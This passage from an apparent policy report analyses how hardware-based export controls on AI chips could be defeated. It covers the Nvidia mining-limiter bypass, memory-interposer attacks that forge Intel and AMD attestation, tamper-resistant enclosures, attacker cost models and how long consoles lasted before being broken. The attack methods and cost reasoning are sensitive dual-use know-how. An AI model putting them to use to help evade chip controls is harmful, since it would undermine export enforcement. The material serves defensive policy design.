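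Nvidia then released a test driver, version 470.05, that lacked part of the limiter. Microsoft also sent it to people trying out early editions of Windows. Nvidia admitted that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development", according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. The card accepted the driver because it came from Nvidia. Nvidia withdrew it, but miners already had copies.

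Tyson (2021), in *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*, reported on 16 March, less than three weeks after the card went on sale, that an Nvidia driver had disabled its limit on cryptocurrency mining speed. Some earlier claims of a hack were wrong, because the miners were mining Ravencoin, which was not the currency the limiter targeted.

Nvidia put a revised limiter on new cards from May 2021. NiceHash, which makes mining software, worked for about a year on bypassing it.

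| Date | Event | Share of full Ethereum speed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | RTX 3060 goes on sale | About 50% |
| March 2021 | Nvidia's mistaken driver | 100% in some configurations |
| May 2021 | Revised limiter on new cards | About 50% |
| August 2021 | NiceHash's first workaround | 70% |
| 7 May 2022 | NiceHash's full workaround, for all but two models | 100% |
| 19 May 2022 | Workaround for those two models, which had a third version of the limiter | 90% |

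TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022) reports that testers independently confirmed the full workaround. Miners only had to install a program.

The partial workaround may have mattered more than the full one. Suppose a $329 card earns $4 a day at full speed, before electricity costs. It pays for itself in 82 days. At half speed it takes 165 days, which might put off a miner who expects the price of Ethereum to fall, but at 70% it takes only 118. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 30 LHR Graphics Cards Now Offer 100% Crypto Mining* reports that miners were already making decent profits at 70 to 80% of full speed. A control that slows an AI chip would have the same weakness, since a buyer who recovers most of the speed may not care about the rest.

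It is hard to tell whether the limiter left more cards for gamers. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* reports that card prices had been falling since about the beginning of 2022, so the fall began before the full workaround came out. TechPowerUp attributes the fall in demand to a crash in cryptocurrency prices and to the change that ended Ethereum mining later that year.

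Nvidia designed the limiter to discourage miners, but it was paid for every card, including those miners bought. A company facing export penalties would presumably release drivers more carefully. No state needed to attack the limiter either, so its history mainly shows what an ordinary software company can do within a year if its customers want a limiter bypassed.

Nvidia had an easier task in one respect than the designer of an AI control would have. Ethereum's rules fixed the calculation, and a miner who changed it earned nothing. A developer training an AI model can rearrange the work in many ways, so a limiter that has to detect training would be much easier to evade. A cap on how many chips can exchange data at high speed avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the chips are calculating.

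### Attestation on rented servers

Several proposals for AI chips rely on attestation by the server's main processor as well as by the GPU. The technology comes from confidential computing, which is meant to let a customer rent a server without trusting the company that runs it. The processor encrypts the customer's data in memory and prevents the operating system from accessing it. Intel's version for whole virtual machines is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Intel also offers SGX, the feature that failed to protect 4K films, on its server processors.

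Nvidia has added confidential computing to its GPUs. Each Blackwell GPU contains a private signing key fused into the silicon at the factory, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. Before a customer sends any secrets, Nvidia's attestation service checks the GPU's signed report together with a report from the Intel or AMD processor beside it.

The server's memory modules plug into slots on its circuit board. In 2025, university researchers used an interposer to attack the connection between the modules and the processor. An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

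| Attack | Published | Researchers | Equipment | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | KU Leuven, Birmingham | Under €50 | Protection of memory in SGX and SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | Georgia Tech, Purdue | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Georgia Tech, Purdue | Under $1,000 | SGX and TDX attestation, secrecy of keys in SEV-SNP |
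| DDRop | September 2026 | KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham, Google | Under $200 | TDX isolation and attestation, with a more limited effect on SEV-SNP |

Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes building it from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Microsoft had similarly underestimated amateurs when it designed the original Xbox.

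### Recognising encrypted data

WireTap and TEE.fail only observe the traffic between the processor and its memory. The processor encrypts each block of data using a key and the block's address, but nothing that changes over time, so writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same encrypted block. An observer can't decrypt a block directly, but he can recognise one he has seen before, and if he knew what it contained then, he knows what it contains now.

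This was enough to expose a signing key. To compute a signature, the processor looks up values in a table, and a secret number determines which ones. Chuang and colleagues recognised the encrypted values and so recovered the number. As with EUCLEAK, a single signature gave them the private key. Intel's system rated the machine as fully up to date, and they could use the machine's key to sign false SGX and TDX reports for software running unprotected on any processor.

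They also got past Nvidia's attestation, though they did not extract a GPU's key. They presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own and ran the work on an unprotected machine. The GPU's signature was genuine, but the Intel processor's report was false, so nothing reliable tied the GPU to the work. A control that relies only on the GPU's own signature, as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence seems to, would not fail in the same way, but that signature shows only that a genuine GPU somewhere responded.

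Some of the other targets were blockchain services, which resemble chip controls because anyone may run a machine and the system is supposed to stay secure even against the operators. In 2022, researchers had used an SGX flaw to extract the master secret of one such service, Secret Network. Chuang and colleagues extracted it again by monitoring the memory.

### Old data that still decrypts

Battering RAM and DDRop interfere with the memory instead of just observing it. BadRAM, which the Battering RAM team published in 2024, misled the processor about how much memory it had and, according to SecurityWeek, needed $10 of equipment. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, but Battering RAM got past them with an interposer that cost less than €50, KU Leuven reported. The fixes therefore raised the price of an attack by at most about €40.

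The DDRop attack makes memory ignore a write, so the old contents stay in place. They still decrypt correctly, and the processor can't tell that they are out of date. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used the attack on Intel TDX to switch a protected virtual machine into a debugging mode and to forge attestation reports. If an AI chip's offline licence kept its balance of remaining operations in this kind of memory, the owner could stop the balance from falling without having to restore an old copy.

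The equipment has also become easier to use. De Meulemeester and colleagues explain that earlier interposers for current DDR5 memory were bulky and required slowing the server's memory, which somebody might notice. Their interposer runs at full speed and takes minutes to install.

An attacker also needs control of the server's software, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. This is an obstacle for a technician who has sneaked into a data centre, but the owner of a smuggled server already has that control. If each GPU is worth $36,000, a server with eight of them holds $288,000 worth, and a $200 interposer adds less than 0.1% to the cost.

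The researchers attacked single machines in laboratories. Nobody has shown that an operator could keep interposers running in thousands of servers for months, or how often the servers would crash. TEE.fail might make this unnecessary, because a key taken from one machine can sign reports for others. To detect this, the verifier would have to notice that one processor seemed to be doing the work of many.

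### Why the makers won't fix it

Intel and AMD accept that the attacks work but consider them outside what their products promise to prevent. Intel pointed to a 2021 document that excluded physical attacks of this kind, and said it would not list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD does not plan to fix TEE.fail either, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

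This position is defensible for cloud computing, where the provider guards the building and has a reputation to lose, but it is much less useful for export controls, where the operator is the attacker. A chip company could keep all its published security promises and still sell a control that a smuggler can defeat for a few hundred dollars.

AMD also considered the physical attack described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* out of scope, but fixed the flaw in December 2025 as an extra precaution. A firmware update could fix that flaw, but the memory encryption is part of the processor's circuitry, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the encryption by updating the processor's internal code. Intel offers an integrity check on newer processors that gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM.

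The weakness largely results from Intel's decision to protect more memory. Its earlier SGX for personal computers encrypted data differently at every write, so an observer could not recognise repeated values, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. On servers, Intel gave up this variation to protect a terabyte, about 2,000 times as much. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust fix in hardware.

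Intel plans to drop SGX from its server processors after the coming Diamond Rapids generation and concentrate on TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Intel did not give security as a reason, and the change will not end the problem, because TEE.fail and DDRop both defeat TDX.

### Forging reports with software alone

Three attacks from 2026 on AMD's SEV-SNP need no equipment. In April researchers at ETH Zurich published Fabricked, which misdirects the processor's internal data traffic during start-up. When the security processor sets up the table of who may use which part of memory, its writes are lost, but it still reports success. The operator can then read the protected memory and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the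 attack worked every time. AMD regarded this attack as its responsibility and released firmware fixes about eight months after the researchers reported it.

Five months later, *Mior* (2026) described a new way to misdirect the same traffic. The attack sends the security processor's reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls, so the start-up checks pass even though the protection is missing.

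The third attack undermines AMD's method of recovering from breaks. AMD gives each firmware version its own signing key. The chip derives each key by repeatedly hashing a permanent secret, with fewer hashes for newer versions. In simplified form, version 3's key comes from 252 hashes and version 4's from 251. Nobody can run a hash backwards, so an attacker who breaks version 3 can't work out the key for version 4, and a customer who insists on version 4 is safe.

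Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the permanent secret from EPYC Milan, the first AMD server processors with SEV-SNP. They could then compute the key for any version, so an old, vulnerable chip could pass for a fully updated one. Milan had been on sale for about five years by then, but Shen and Qin note that other researchers had already extracted such secrets with voltage glitches in 2021, the year Milan came out. The protection had therefore lasted only months against an attacker who owned the server.

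### Checking who holds the machine

Some designers have responded to the physical attacks by trying to establish whose building a server is in. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that ordinary attestation reports leave this out. Under Sakurai's scheme, a cloud provider or a bank signs a certificate for the identification number of every processor it manages. A customer checks that the number in the attestation report matches a certificate, and this check adds about five milliseconds. If the organisation sells the machine, it cancels the certificate.

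Sakurai's scheme is circular as a remedy for smuggling. It makes attestation trustworthy by relying on someone who already knows where the chip is and guards it, but the chip's location is what an export control is supposed to establish. The scheme also assumes that no attacker can reach the organisation's own machines.

An American cloud company could still use it for the narrower purpose of certifying the chips in its own buildings, and officials could treat all other chips as unverified. The Chip Security Act already allows a similar option. This arrangement depends more on the company's honesty than on the chip.

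Proposals for verifying AI work often adopt the same exclusion of physical attacks and leave the underlying problem unsolved. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for attesting to the properties of large AI models, relies on the security of Intel's TDX and Nvidia's H100 and does not cover GPU swapping or attacks on memory connections. It could help an honest company prove its claims to a customer, but a government checking on a hostile operator would have to assume that the operator would try these attacks.

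### Rebuilt graphics cards

None of these attacks requires much soldering skill, but workshops in China have plenty of it. They rebuild Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card with 48 gigabytes of memory, twice the original amount, so that it can run larger AI models. They remove the processor and solder it to a new circuit board with room for more memory chips. The processor has many tiny contacts underneath, and one bad joint can ruin an expensive part. The workshops sell these cards, so they must succeed often enough to make a profit.

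Workshops of this kind threaten any control that sits on the board instead of in the processor. If a chip maker added a separate location module or a tamper-evident seal to the board, a workshop might move the processor to a board without it. The maker could prevent this by having the processor start only if it detects the module, but the module would then need its own key, and communication between the two would have to be secure against someone with access to the wires.

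The rebuilt cards don't show that anyone can extract a key from an Nvidia processor, because the workshops move the processor intact. Gaming cards are also easier to rebuild than data-centre GPUs would be, because a gaming card's memory chips are on the board, where a technician can reach them, while a data-centre GPU's memory is inside the same package as the processor.

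## How does a data-centre AI chip differ from a console?

Console hackers have mostly been hobbyists working on machines that cost a few hundred dollars, and some of them worried about prosecution. A government that wants restricted AI chips can use a state laboratory, and its courts are unlikely to punish anyone for defeating an American control. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that a state openly breaking an agreement might have thousands of technical experts look for flaws. The chips' higher price also justifies much more effort to hack them. Microsoft wanted a hack of the Xbox One to cost at least $600 per console, which is 2% of the price of a $30,000 GPU.

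### Advantages for the defender

To train a large model, an AI developer needs thousands of chips to work together for weeks. Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3 model on 16,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. The run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or about nine times a day, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware. If a method of defeating a control made each chip crash one extra time a year, a console's owner would hardly notice, but 16,000 chips would have about 44 extra crashes a day. Extra crashes matter less to someone who only runs finished models, because they can divide the work among small groups of chips, so that a crash stops only one group.

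Thousands of chips are also hard to hide. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so 10,000 of them draw up to about 12 megawatts, not counting cooling. Ansari (2026) reviews 20 proposed mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and considers power monitoring good enough today to find large clusters, although power data alone can't be used to distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

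Few organisations buy AI chips at data-centre scale, so a chip maker can know its big customers much better than a console maker can know its buyers. Those customers also want drivers, security updates and replacement parts for years. A smuggler has to do without this support or get it through a front company.

Time also helps the defender. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that a generation of chips stops being useful for the most advanced AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor comes out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers have to start again if the maker fixes the flaw they exploited in its next generation of chips.

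### What an attack costs per chip

A simple model shows how these differences combine. Defeating a control pays if

*F*/*N* + *c* + *L*(1 − *y*)/*y* < *G*

*F* is the one-off cost of research, and *N* is the number of working chips the attacker ends up with. The work costs *c* per working chip, including time spent on failures. *L* is the price of a chip, *y* is the share of chips that survive the work, and *G* is the attacker's gain from each unlocked chip.

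The third term is the cost of the chips he destroys. He needs 1/*y* chips on average to get one that works, so he ruins (1 − *y*)/*y* chips for each working one. If 90% survive, he ruins one chip for every nine that work, which adds $3,333 to the cost of each working chip when *L* is $30,000. If only half survive, he ruins one for each that works, which adds $30,000.

The following table uses invented figures, with $50 million for research and $1,000 of work per chip.

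| Working chips | Share that survive | Research per chip | Ruined chips, per working chip | Total per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% | $5,000 | $3,333 | $9,333 |
| 10,000 | 50% | $5,000 | $30,000 | $36,000 |
| 100 | 90% | $500,000 | $3,333 | $504,333 |
| 100 | 50% | $500,000 | $30,000 | $531,000 |

Suppose a smuggler's customers will pay $15,000 more than the legal price for an unlocked chip. Only the first row is then profitable. With 90% of chips surviving, each contributes $10,667 towards the $50 million, so he needs about 4,700 of them to break even. That number is realistic, since Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling, said in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. A government might value an unlocked chip well above its market price, which could make the second row worthwhile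 too.

A high chip price helps the attacker because labour adds proportionally less to the cost, but it doesn't reduce the proportional loss from ruined units. Skilled labour worth $1,000 is twice the price of a $500 console but only about 3% of the price of a $30,000 chip. Ruining half the units doubles the cost of each surviving unit, whether it is a console or a GPU.

A software flaw is the best outcome for the attacker, because *c* is then close to zero and he ruins no chips. His cost per chip is about *F*/*N*, which falls as he gets more chips. If he has to work on the silicon, he pays for labour and ruined chips however many chips he has. The designer should therefore try to force the attacker to work physically on every chip.

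### Why each chip needs its own key

Suppose that reading a key out of a chip costs $10,000 in laboratory work for each success and ruins half the chips. Counting the ruined chips, each extracted key then costs $40,000, excluding research. An attacker who needs the keys to 10,000 chips would spend $400 million if every chip has its own key, but only $40,000, or $4 a chip, if they all share one.

A stronger cipher would change neither figure, because the attacker reads the key from the silicon instead of guessing it. Giving each chip its own key raises the attacker's costs, but only if no master key can replace the separate keys, as KeeLoq's manufacturer key could, and if the attestation server detects when one key is used for many chips.

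Offline licensing can work without a valuable secret in the chip, because the chip only has to check the licence provider's signature. In the design that O'Gara and colleagues describe, each licence names one chip and has a higher number than the one before, so the owner can't use it on another chip or use it twice. An attacker must alter the public key stored in the chip, the usage meter or the circuit that slows the chip down, and must repeat this on every chip unless he finds a flaw in the firmware.

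### Checking a sample of chips

If inspectors can visit a data centre, the chips don't have to resist tampering completely. They only have to show it afterwards. Suppose that the operator has tampered with a share *p* of the chips and inspectors check *n* chips at random. The chance that they find at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If inspectors check 30 chips, they have a 96% chance of catching an operator who has altered 10% of the chips, but only a 26% chance if he has altered 1%. The total number of chips hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample. To have a 95% chance of catching an operator who has altered 1%, inspectors would need to check about 300 chips. Eight visits with 30 checks each would give them a 91% chance, if he kept the same number of altered chips throughout.

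An operator can therefore reduce his risk by altering very few chips, but this raises the research cost per chip. If he alters 1% of the chips in a data centre of 10,000, the $50 million of research comes to $500,000 for each of the 100 altered chips. Inspection and the cost of research work well together against an operator who needs many altered chips, but badly if he needs only one, for example to extract a key that all the chips share.

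The 96% figure holds only if inspectors recognise tampering whenever they see it. If they miss half of the altered chips they examine, it falls to 79%. Petrie and Aarne suggest seals and round-the-clock cameras of the kind used to monitor nuclear material, and most data centres already have cameras. Some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be difficult to do this unnoticed to a large share of a data centre's chips. An operator might also claim to have lost the altered chips, so inspectors need to choose which chips to examine from a list of serial numbers and treat too many missing chips as evidence of tampering.

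Employees may also report tampering, so Petrie and Aarne expect a company to involve only a few trusted people. That limits how many chips it can alter, although dozens of Volkswagen employees helped alter the company's cars to cheat in emissions tests.

Ansari argues that governments should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, backed by inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, because no hardware is completely tamper-proof. This makes sense for a treaty or for a legal customer who wants to keep buying chips. It does little when smugglers have taken chips to an unknown building, where nobody can inspect them, or when a government openly refuses inspections and so has no need to hide tampering. In those cases, the controls depend on how well the chip resists tampering.

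### The record of bank security modules

The strongest self-protecting devices on sale are hardware security modules, which banks use to store the keys that protect PINs and payments. A company that issued licences for AI chips would probably keep its signing key in one, because a thief with that key could license every chip.

*Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes products whose physical protection ranges from a simple switch under the lid to a full sensor mesh. The American standard for these modules, FIPS 140, has four levels. From Level 3 up, a module has to detect physical attacks and erase its secrets. Amazon's Level 3 module has a hard metal case with a removable cover and an internal switch that triggers the erasure. Level 4 requires protection on all sides. *SpaceTEE* (2017) found that only 13 of 332 modules on an official list met its physical requirements.

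Petrie and Aarne counted four Level 4 devices on sale in 2025, from IBM and Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any of them. Consoles and smart cards have a much worse record. But banks keep these devices in guarded rooms and don't want to defeat them, so the devices have faced few attackers with unlimited access. The manufacturers also publish little about how the defences work. Petrie and Aarne believe that a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they could not estimate the cost per device, the figure most needed for the cost model.

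A well-known attack on IBM's 4758 module left its enclosure intact. In *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, which Petrie and Aarne cite, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge University explained how a dishonest bank employee could get the keys out through the module's own banking software. The software allowed each command, but its designers had not foreseen what the commands could do in combination.

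One step was to make the module create thousands of keys and encrypt the same test message with each. The attacker then needed to find only one of those keys. With 16,384 keys, the search for a 56-bit key shrinks from 7.2 × 10¹⁶ possibilities to about 4.4 × 10¹². Bond and Clayton could run this search with a circuit board that cost about $1,000. The attacker could then have the module export its other keys, encrypted with the key he had found.

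A tamper sensor can't detect an attack like this, because the attacker only sends commands. Any enclosure around an AI chip would have the same limitation. The processor inside would have to accept updates, licences and a customer's programs, and an attacker could look for mistakes in how it handles each of them.

### An enclosure around an AI chip

The most developed proposal of this kind is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second, simpler chip called the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, so it could count the AI chip's calculations, sign reports about them and block work that broke a rule. It could also stop the AI chip if the owner failed to install a regular update,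 perhaps one every three months. The guarantee processor's design would be public so that rival governments could check it for back doors.

If someone breaks into the enclosure, sensors make the device erase its keys. This protects attestation, since the chip can no longer sign reports. But smugglers may not care about reports if the chip can still run computations. To stop them, the device has to destroy the chip before they can disable the sensors. Petrie and Aarne list several ways to do this, such as a capacitor that sends too high a voltage through the chip, or a thin layer of explosive-like powder that burns it.

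The sensors need power even when the chip is in a warehouse or on a ship. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) explains that the first enclosures used batteries, which shortened the device's life. Newer ones calculate a key from the electrical properties of the mesh, which differ slightly from one enclosure to the next. Damage to the mesh changes those properties and destroys the key, even without power.

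A designer could use the mesh key, which is unique to each enclosure, to encrypt the firmware that the chip needs to start. But Petrie and Aarne point out that if all chips run the same firmware, an attacker needs only one unencrypted copy, which a single employee of the chip maker could leak.

The sensors also have to ignore ordinary changes in temperature, which is harder around a chip that gives off 1,200 watts. If each enclosure destroyed its chip by mistake once in 100 years on average, a cluster of 16,000 chips would lose 160 a year, worth $4.8 million. O'Gara and colleagues note that most research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and other low-power chips, and that nobody has tested the existing methods extensively on AI chips.

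### Heat, repairs and fast links

A bank's module can sit in a closed metal case, but an AI chip's heat has to get out. The protective layer could go between the chip and its cooler, where it must be very thin and conduct heat well. Alternatively, the cooler could go inside the enclosure, which would then need openings for air or liquid. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path for a probe, with radio sensors to detect any change in its shape. For liquid cooling, a sealed loop inside could pass its heat to a second loop outside.

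The enclosure could hold one chip, a tray of several, or a whole rack of 72. Larger enclosures are easier to design because they don't have to fit tightly around a particular chip, but an attacker who opens one gets everything inside. They also make repairs difficult. If each chip had a 5% chance of needing a repair in a given year, about 97% of 72-chip racks would contain at least one faulty chip by the end of it. The operator could install spare chips and leave the faulty ones inside, or let a trusted technician open the rack, but opening it for repairs gives an attacker a way to disguise tampering as maintenance.

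More of the data has to travel outside a small enclosure than a large one, and an attacker could read or change it there. The device therefore has to encrypt the data and check that it arrives unaltered, which Petrie and Aarne estimate takes about 75 operations per byte. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, and the share of that capacity used depends on which links leave the enclosure.

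| Link | Data per second | Share of the chip's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its own memory | 3,000 gigabytes | 11% |
| NVLink, between neighbouring GPUs | 900 gigabytes | 3% |
| PCIe, towards the wider network | 128 gigabytes | 0.5% |

Circuits built for encryption could reduce this overhead, but the memory still clearly belongs inside the enclosure with the chip. A rack-sized enclosure would also keep the NVLink traffic inside, but it would make repairs harder. With a smaller enclosure, the designer would have to encrypt that traffic too.

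Ansari describes another design by Petrie, which has no enclosure and scatters about 10,000 small off-switches across the chip. Each controls an essential circuit and needs its own valid licence. At 40,000 transistors each, they would take up 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. An attacker with an ion beam would have to deal with thousands of them on every chip, which would make *c* very large. But if the switches are identical, they would all share any design flaw.

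AI companies may be willing to pay for some of this protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for guarding valuable AI models against theft, calls for chips that protect a model even when someone attacks the hardware physically. In that case the owner and the designer both want the protection to work, as with secure boot on an iPhone. To enforce export controls, though, the same enclosure would also have to keep out the owner.

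Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. In April 2026 Ansari still classed it as needing research, and cited an estimate that controls built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that older chips would keep running for years with few or no such guarantees, so a smuggler could at first buy those to avoid the enclosures.

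## How long would controls on AI chips survive?

The best starting point for a forecast is how long the protection on comparable products lasted. In this table, a system is renewable if its maker could restore the protection for existing customers. The times run from release to the first public break, though what counts as a break varies between industries.

| System | Survival time | How the break spread | Renewable? |
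|---|---|---|---|
| GameCube | 12 months | Class break | No |
| Xbox | 4 months | Class break, modchip in each console | No |
| Nintendo DS | 6 months | Class break | No |
| PSP | 2 months | Class break | Yes |
| Xbox 360 | 12 months | Class break | Yes |
| Wii | 1 month | Class break | Partly |
| PlayStation 3 | About 4 years | Class break | Partly |
| 3DS | About 2½ years | Class break | Until 2017 |
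| PlayStation Vita | About 4½ years | Class break | Yes |
| PlayStation 4 | About 2 years | Class break | Yes |
| Xbox One | 12 years 4 months | 2013 model only, new glitch at each start | Not the boot ROM |
| Switch | 13 months | Class break | Only in new units |
| PlayStation 5 | Just under 2 years | Class break | Yes |
| Switch 2 | 16 months | Class break | Yes |
| Sky 09 card | Under 17 months | Class break | Yes, with new cards |
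| DirecTV H card | A few months | Class break | Yes, with new cards |
| DirecTV HU card | Nearly 2 years | Class break | Yes, with new cards |
| CSS (DVD) | About 3 years | Class break | No |
| HDCP 1 | About 10 years | Class break | No |
| AACS (Blu-ray) | Under a year | Class break until keys change | For new discs |
| BD+ | About 5 months | Class break | For new discs |
| AACS 2 | About 2 years | Film by film | For new discs |
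| Lexmark T520 and T620 chips | 17 months | Class break | Partly |
| HP Laser 136w chip | 9 months | Class break | Partly |
| HP Laser 408dn chip | 3 months | Class break | Partly |
| HP CF289A chip | More than 18 months | Class break | Partly |
| Mifare Classic | 8 years or more | Class break | No |
| Infineon signature library | More than 14 years | Unit by unit | Mostly in new devices |
| RP2350 | Under 5 months | Unit by unit | Only in new units |
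| RTX 3060 mining limiter | Under 3 weeks | Class break | Only in new cards |
| Revised mining limiter | 3 months in part, 12 in full | Class break | Only in new cards |
| AMD SEV-SNP on Milan | Months | One key can sign for many chips | No |

The median of these 32 times is a little over a year. Only four systems lasted more than five years, and three of those times are poor evidence that the system was strong. Cryptographers had described how to break HDCP nine years before the leak, the Mifare Classic depended on a secret cipher, and apparently nobody had tried a side-channel attack on Infineon's algorithm. Only the Xbox One lasted that long while skilled people were known to be attacking it.

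### How fragile the average is

The seven consoles in *Playstation 3 Hacking* lasted a median of 6 months. Adding the Xbox One, at about 148 months, raises the median to 9 months and the mean from 12 months to 29. The median for all 14 consoles in the table above is 14.5 months, or 12.5 if the PlayStation 3's time is counted from when Sony began removing Linux. So someone could honestly give anything from six months to more than two years as the average time a console lasted.

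These figures include breaks that the maker closed with an update within weeks. For a control built into a chip, a better guide is how long it took to find a flaw that no update can fix. That time is reasonably clear for six consoles: 4 months for the Xbox, 13 months for the Switch, 4 years for the PlayStation 3, about 6 years for both the Xbox 360 and the 3DS, and 12 years for the Xbox One. The median is 5 years.

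That calculation wrongly leaves out consoles that nobody has broken in this way. The 2007 version of Steil's table has "not yet" in the PlayStation 3's row. Statisticians call an entry like this censored, meaning that the observation ended before the event happened. The median for the other six consoles was 5 months. Counting the PlayStation 3 as "more than 13 months" raises the median to 6, and it stayed at 6 after hackers broke the PlayStation 3.

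The PlayStation 5 (after about 6 years) and the Switch 2 (after about 18 months) are censored in the same way, since neither has a confirmed unfixable break. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, starts with all eight consoles. At each break, it multiplies the surviving share by the fraction of consoles still under observation that did not break. The share falls to 7/8 when the Xbox breaks and to 6/8 when the Switch does. The Switch 2 then drops out of the count without lowering the share. When the PlayStation 3 breaks at 4 years, it is one of five consoles left, so the share falls to 0.75 × 4/5 = 0.6. At about 6 years, two of the remaining four break and the share falls to 0.3, which is below half, so the median is about 6 years instead of 5.

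The sample of systems is biased, and better calculations can't correct that. People write about products that failed in interesting ways, and Steil compiled his table to argue that hackers eventually break every popular locked-down system. Such lists leave out systems that nobody bothered to attack, such as an obscure payment terminal, which makes controls look weaker than they are. Secret breaks make controls look stronger, because the hacked systems appear unbroken in the record. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

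### Adjusting for the attacker

The newer consoles lasted about two years before hackers found a useful software flaw, and consoles in general lasted about six before someone found a flaw that no update could fix. If the chance of finding a flaw is proportional to the work people put in, doubling the work halves the wait. A firm that put as much work into an AI chip as the hackers put into consoles would need about two years to find the first kind of flaw and about six to find the second. A state that did four times as much work would need about six months and 18 months.

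In practice, four teams don't work four times as fast as one, because they try many of the same ideas. AI systems could shorten the search, as Codex did for the Switch 2, but a chip company can also use them to find flaws before shipping the chip.

Ansari divides attackers into commercial companies, which mostly attack software; well-funded groups outside government, which can also use glitches and power analysis; and states, which can open chips and edit their circuits. Ansari may underrate companies, since firms that copy printer cartridge chips have defeated encrypted hardware for profit. Ansari also thinks even a state could not afford to edit thousands of chips one by one. A state would do better to plant a back door while the chip is being designed or made, because every unit would then contain it.

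### Ping-based location checks

A location check relies on a private key inside the chip. If a smuggler extracts the key, a cheap computer in Singapore can answer the check in place of a GPU in China. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel consider this a real weakness. They propose recognising each GPU by the physical quirks of its hardware instead of a stored key, and achieved up to 100% accuracy in small tests. The tests don't show whether an attacker could learn to imitate a fingerprint.

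The closest precedents are the YubiKey and AMD's server processors, whose keys researchers extracted in laboratories. If the attacker has to do this for every GPU, the break spreads slowly. A software flaw that exposes the keys would be much worse. Nvidia could patch the flaw but could not replace a copied key that is fused into the silicon. The verifier could still revoke any key that seemed to be in two places.

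A smuggler could also disconnect the GPU. The server would get no reply, and officials would have to find out whether the chip was stolen, scrapped or switched off. A location check can therefore alert officials to possible smuggling, but it can't prevent it. Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, defend it on those terms. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), one of them, Jacob Feldgoise, says it would generate leads for investigators and force smugglers to spend money on evasion. CSET looked for methods that were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found only two, pings and physical inspections. It then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them.

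Estimates of what the checks would cost differ, but all are low. Ansari cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years for several dozen servers. Transformer reports an estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. At $30,000 each, those chips would be worth $13.5 billion, so the checks would pay for themselves even if they caught only a tiny share of the smuggling for a year or two.

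### Expiring licences

A chip can check a licence with the issuer's public key, so it doesn't need to hold a secret. Ansari describes a scheme from RAND, an American research organisation, in which an unlicensed GPU would drop to 1% of its normal performance. This would be quickest to build in firmware, using the chip's existing security features. But the chip would then make the decision in one place, like a console checking a signature at start-up, and an attacker who took over that place would control the chip.

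The Switch is the most relevant precedent. If Nvidia made another mistake like the one in the Switch's boot ROM, one published method could unlock a whole generation of chips. An ordinary firmware flaw would do less damage because honest owners would get the patch with their next licence. Smugglers would refuse the patch, as owners of jailbroken consoles do. But chips smuggled after the patch would already have the new firmware and would take another flaw to unlock.

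### Usage metering

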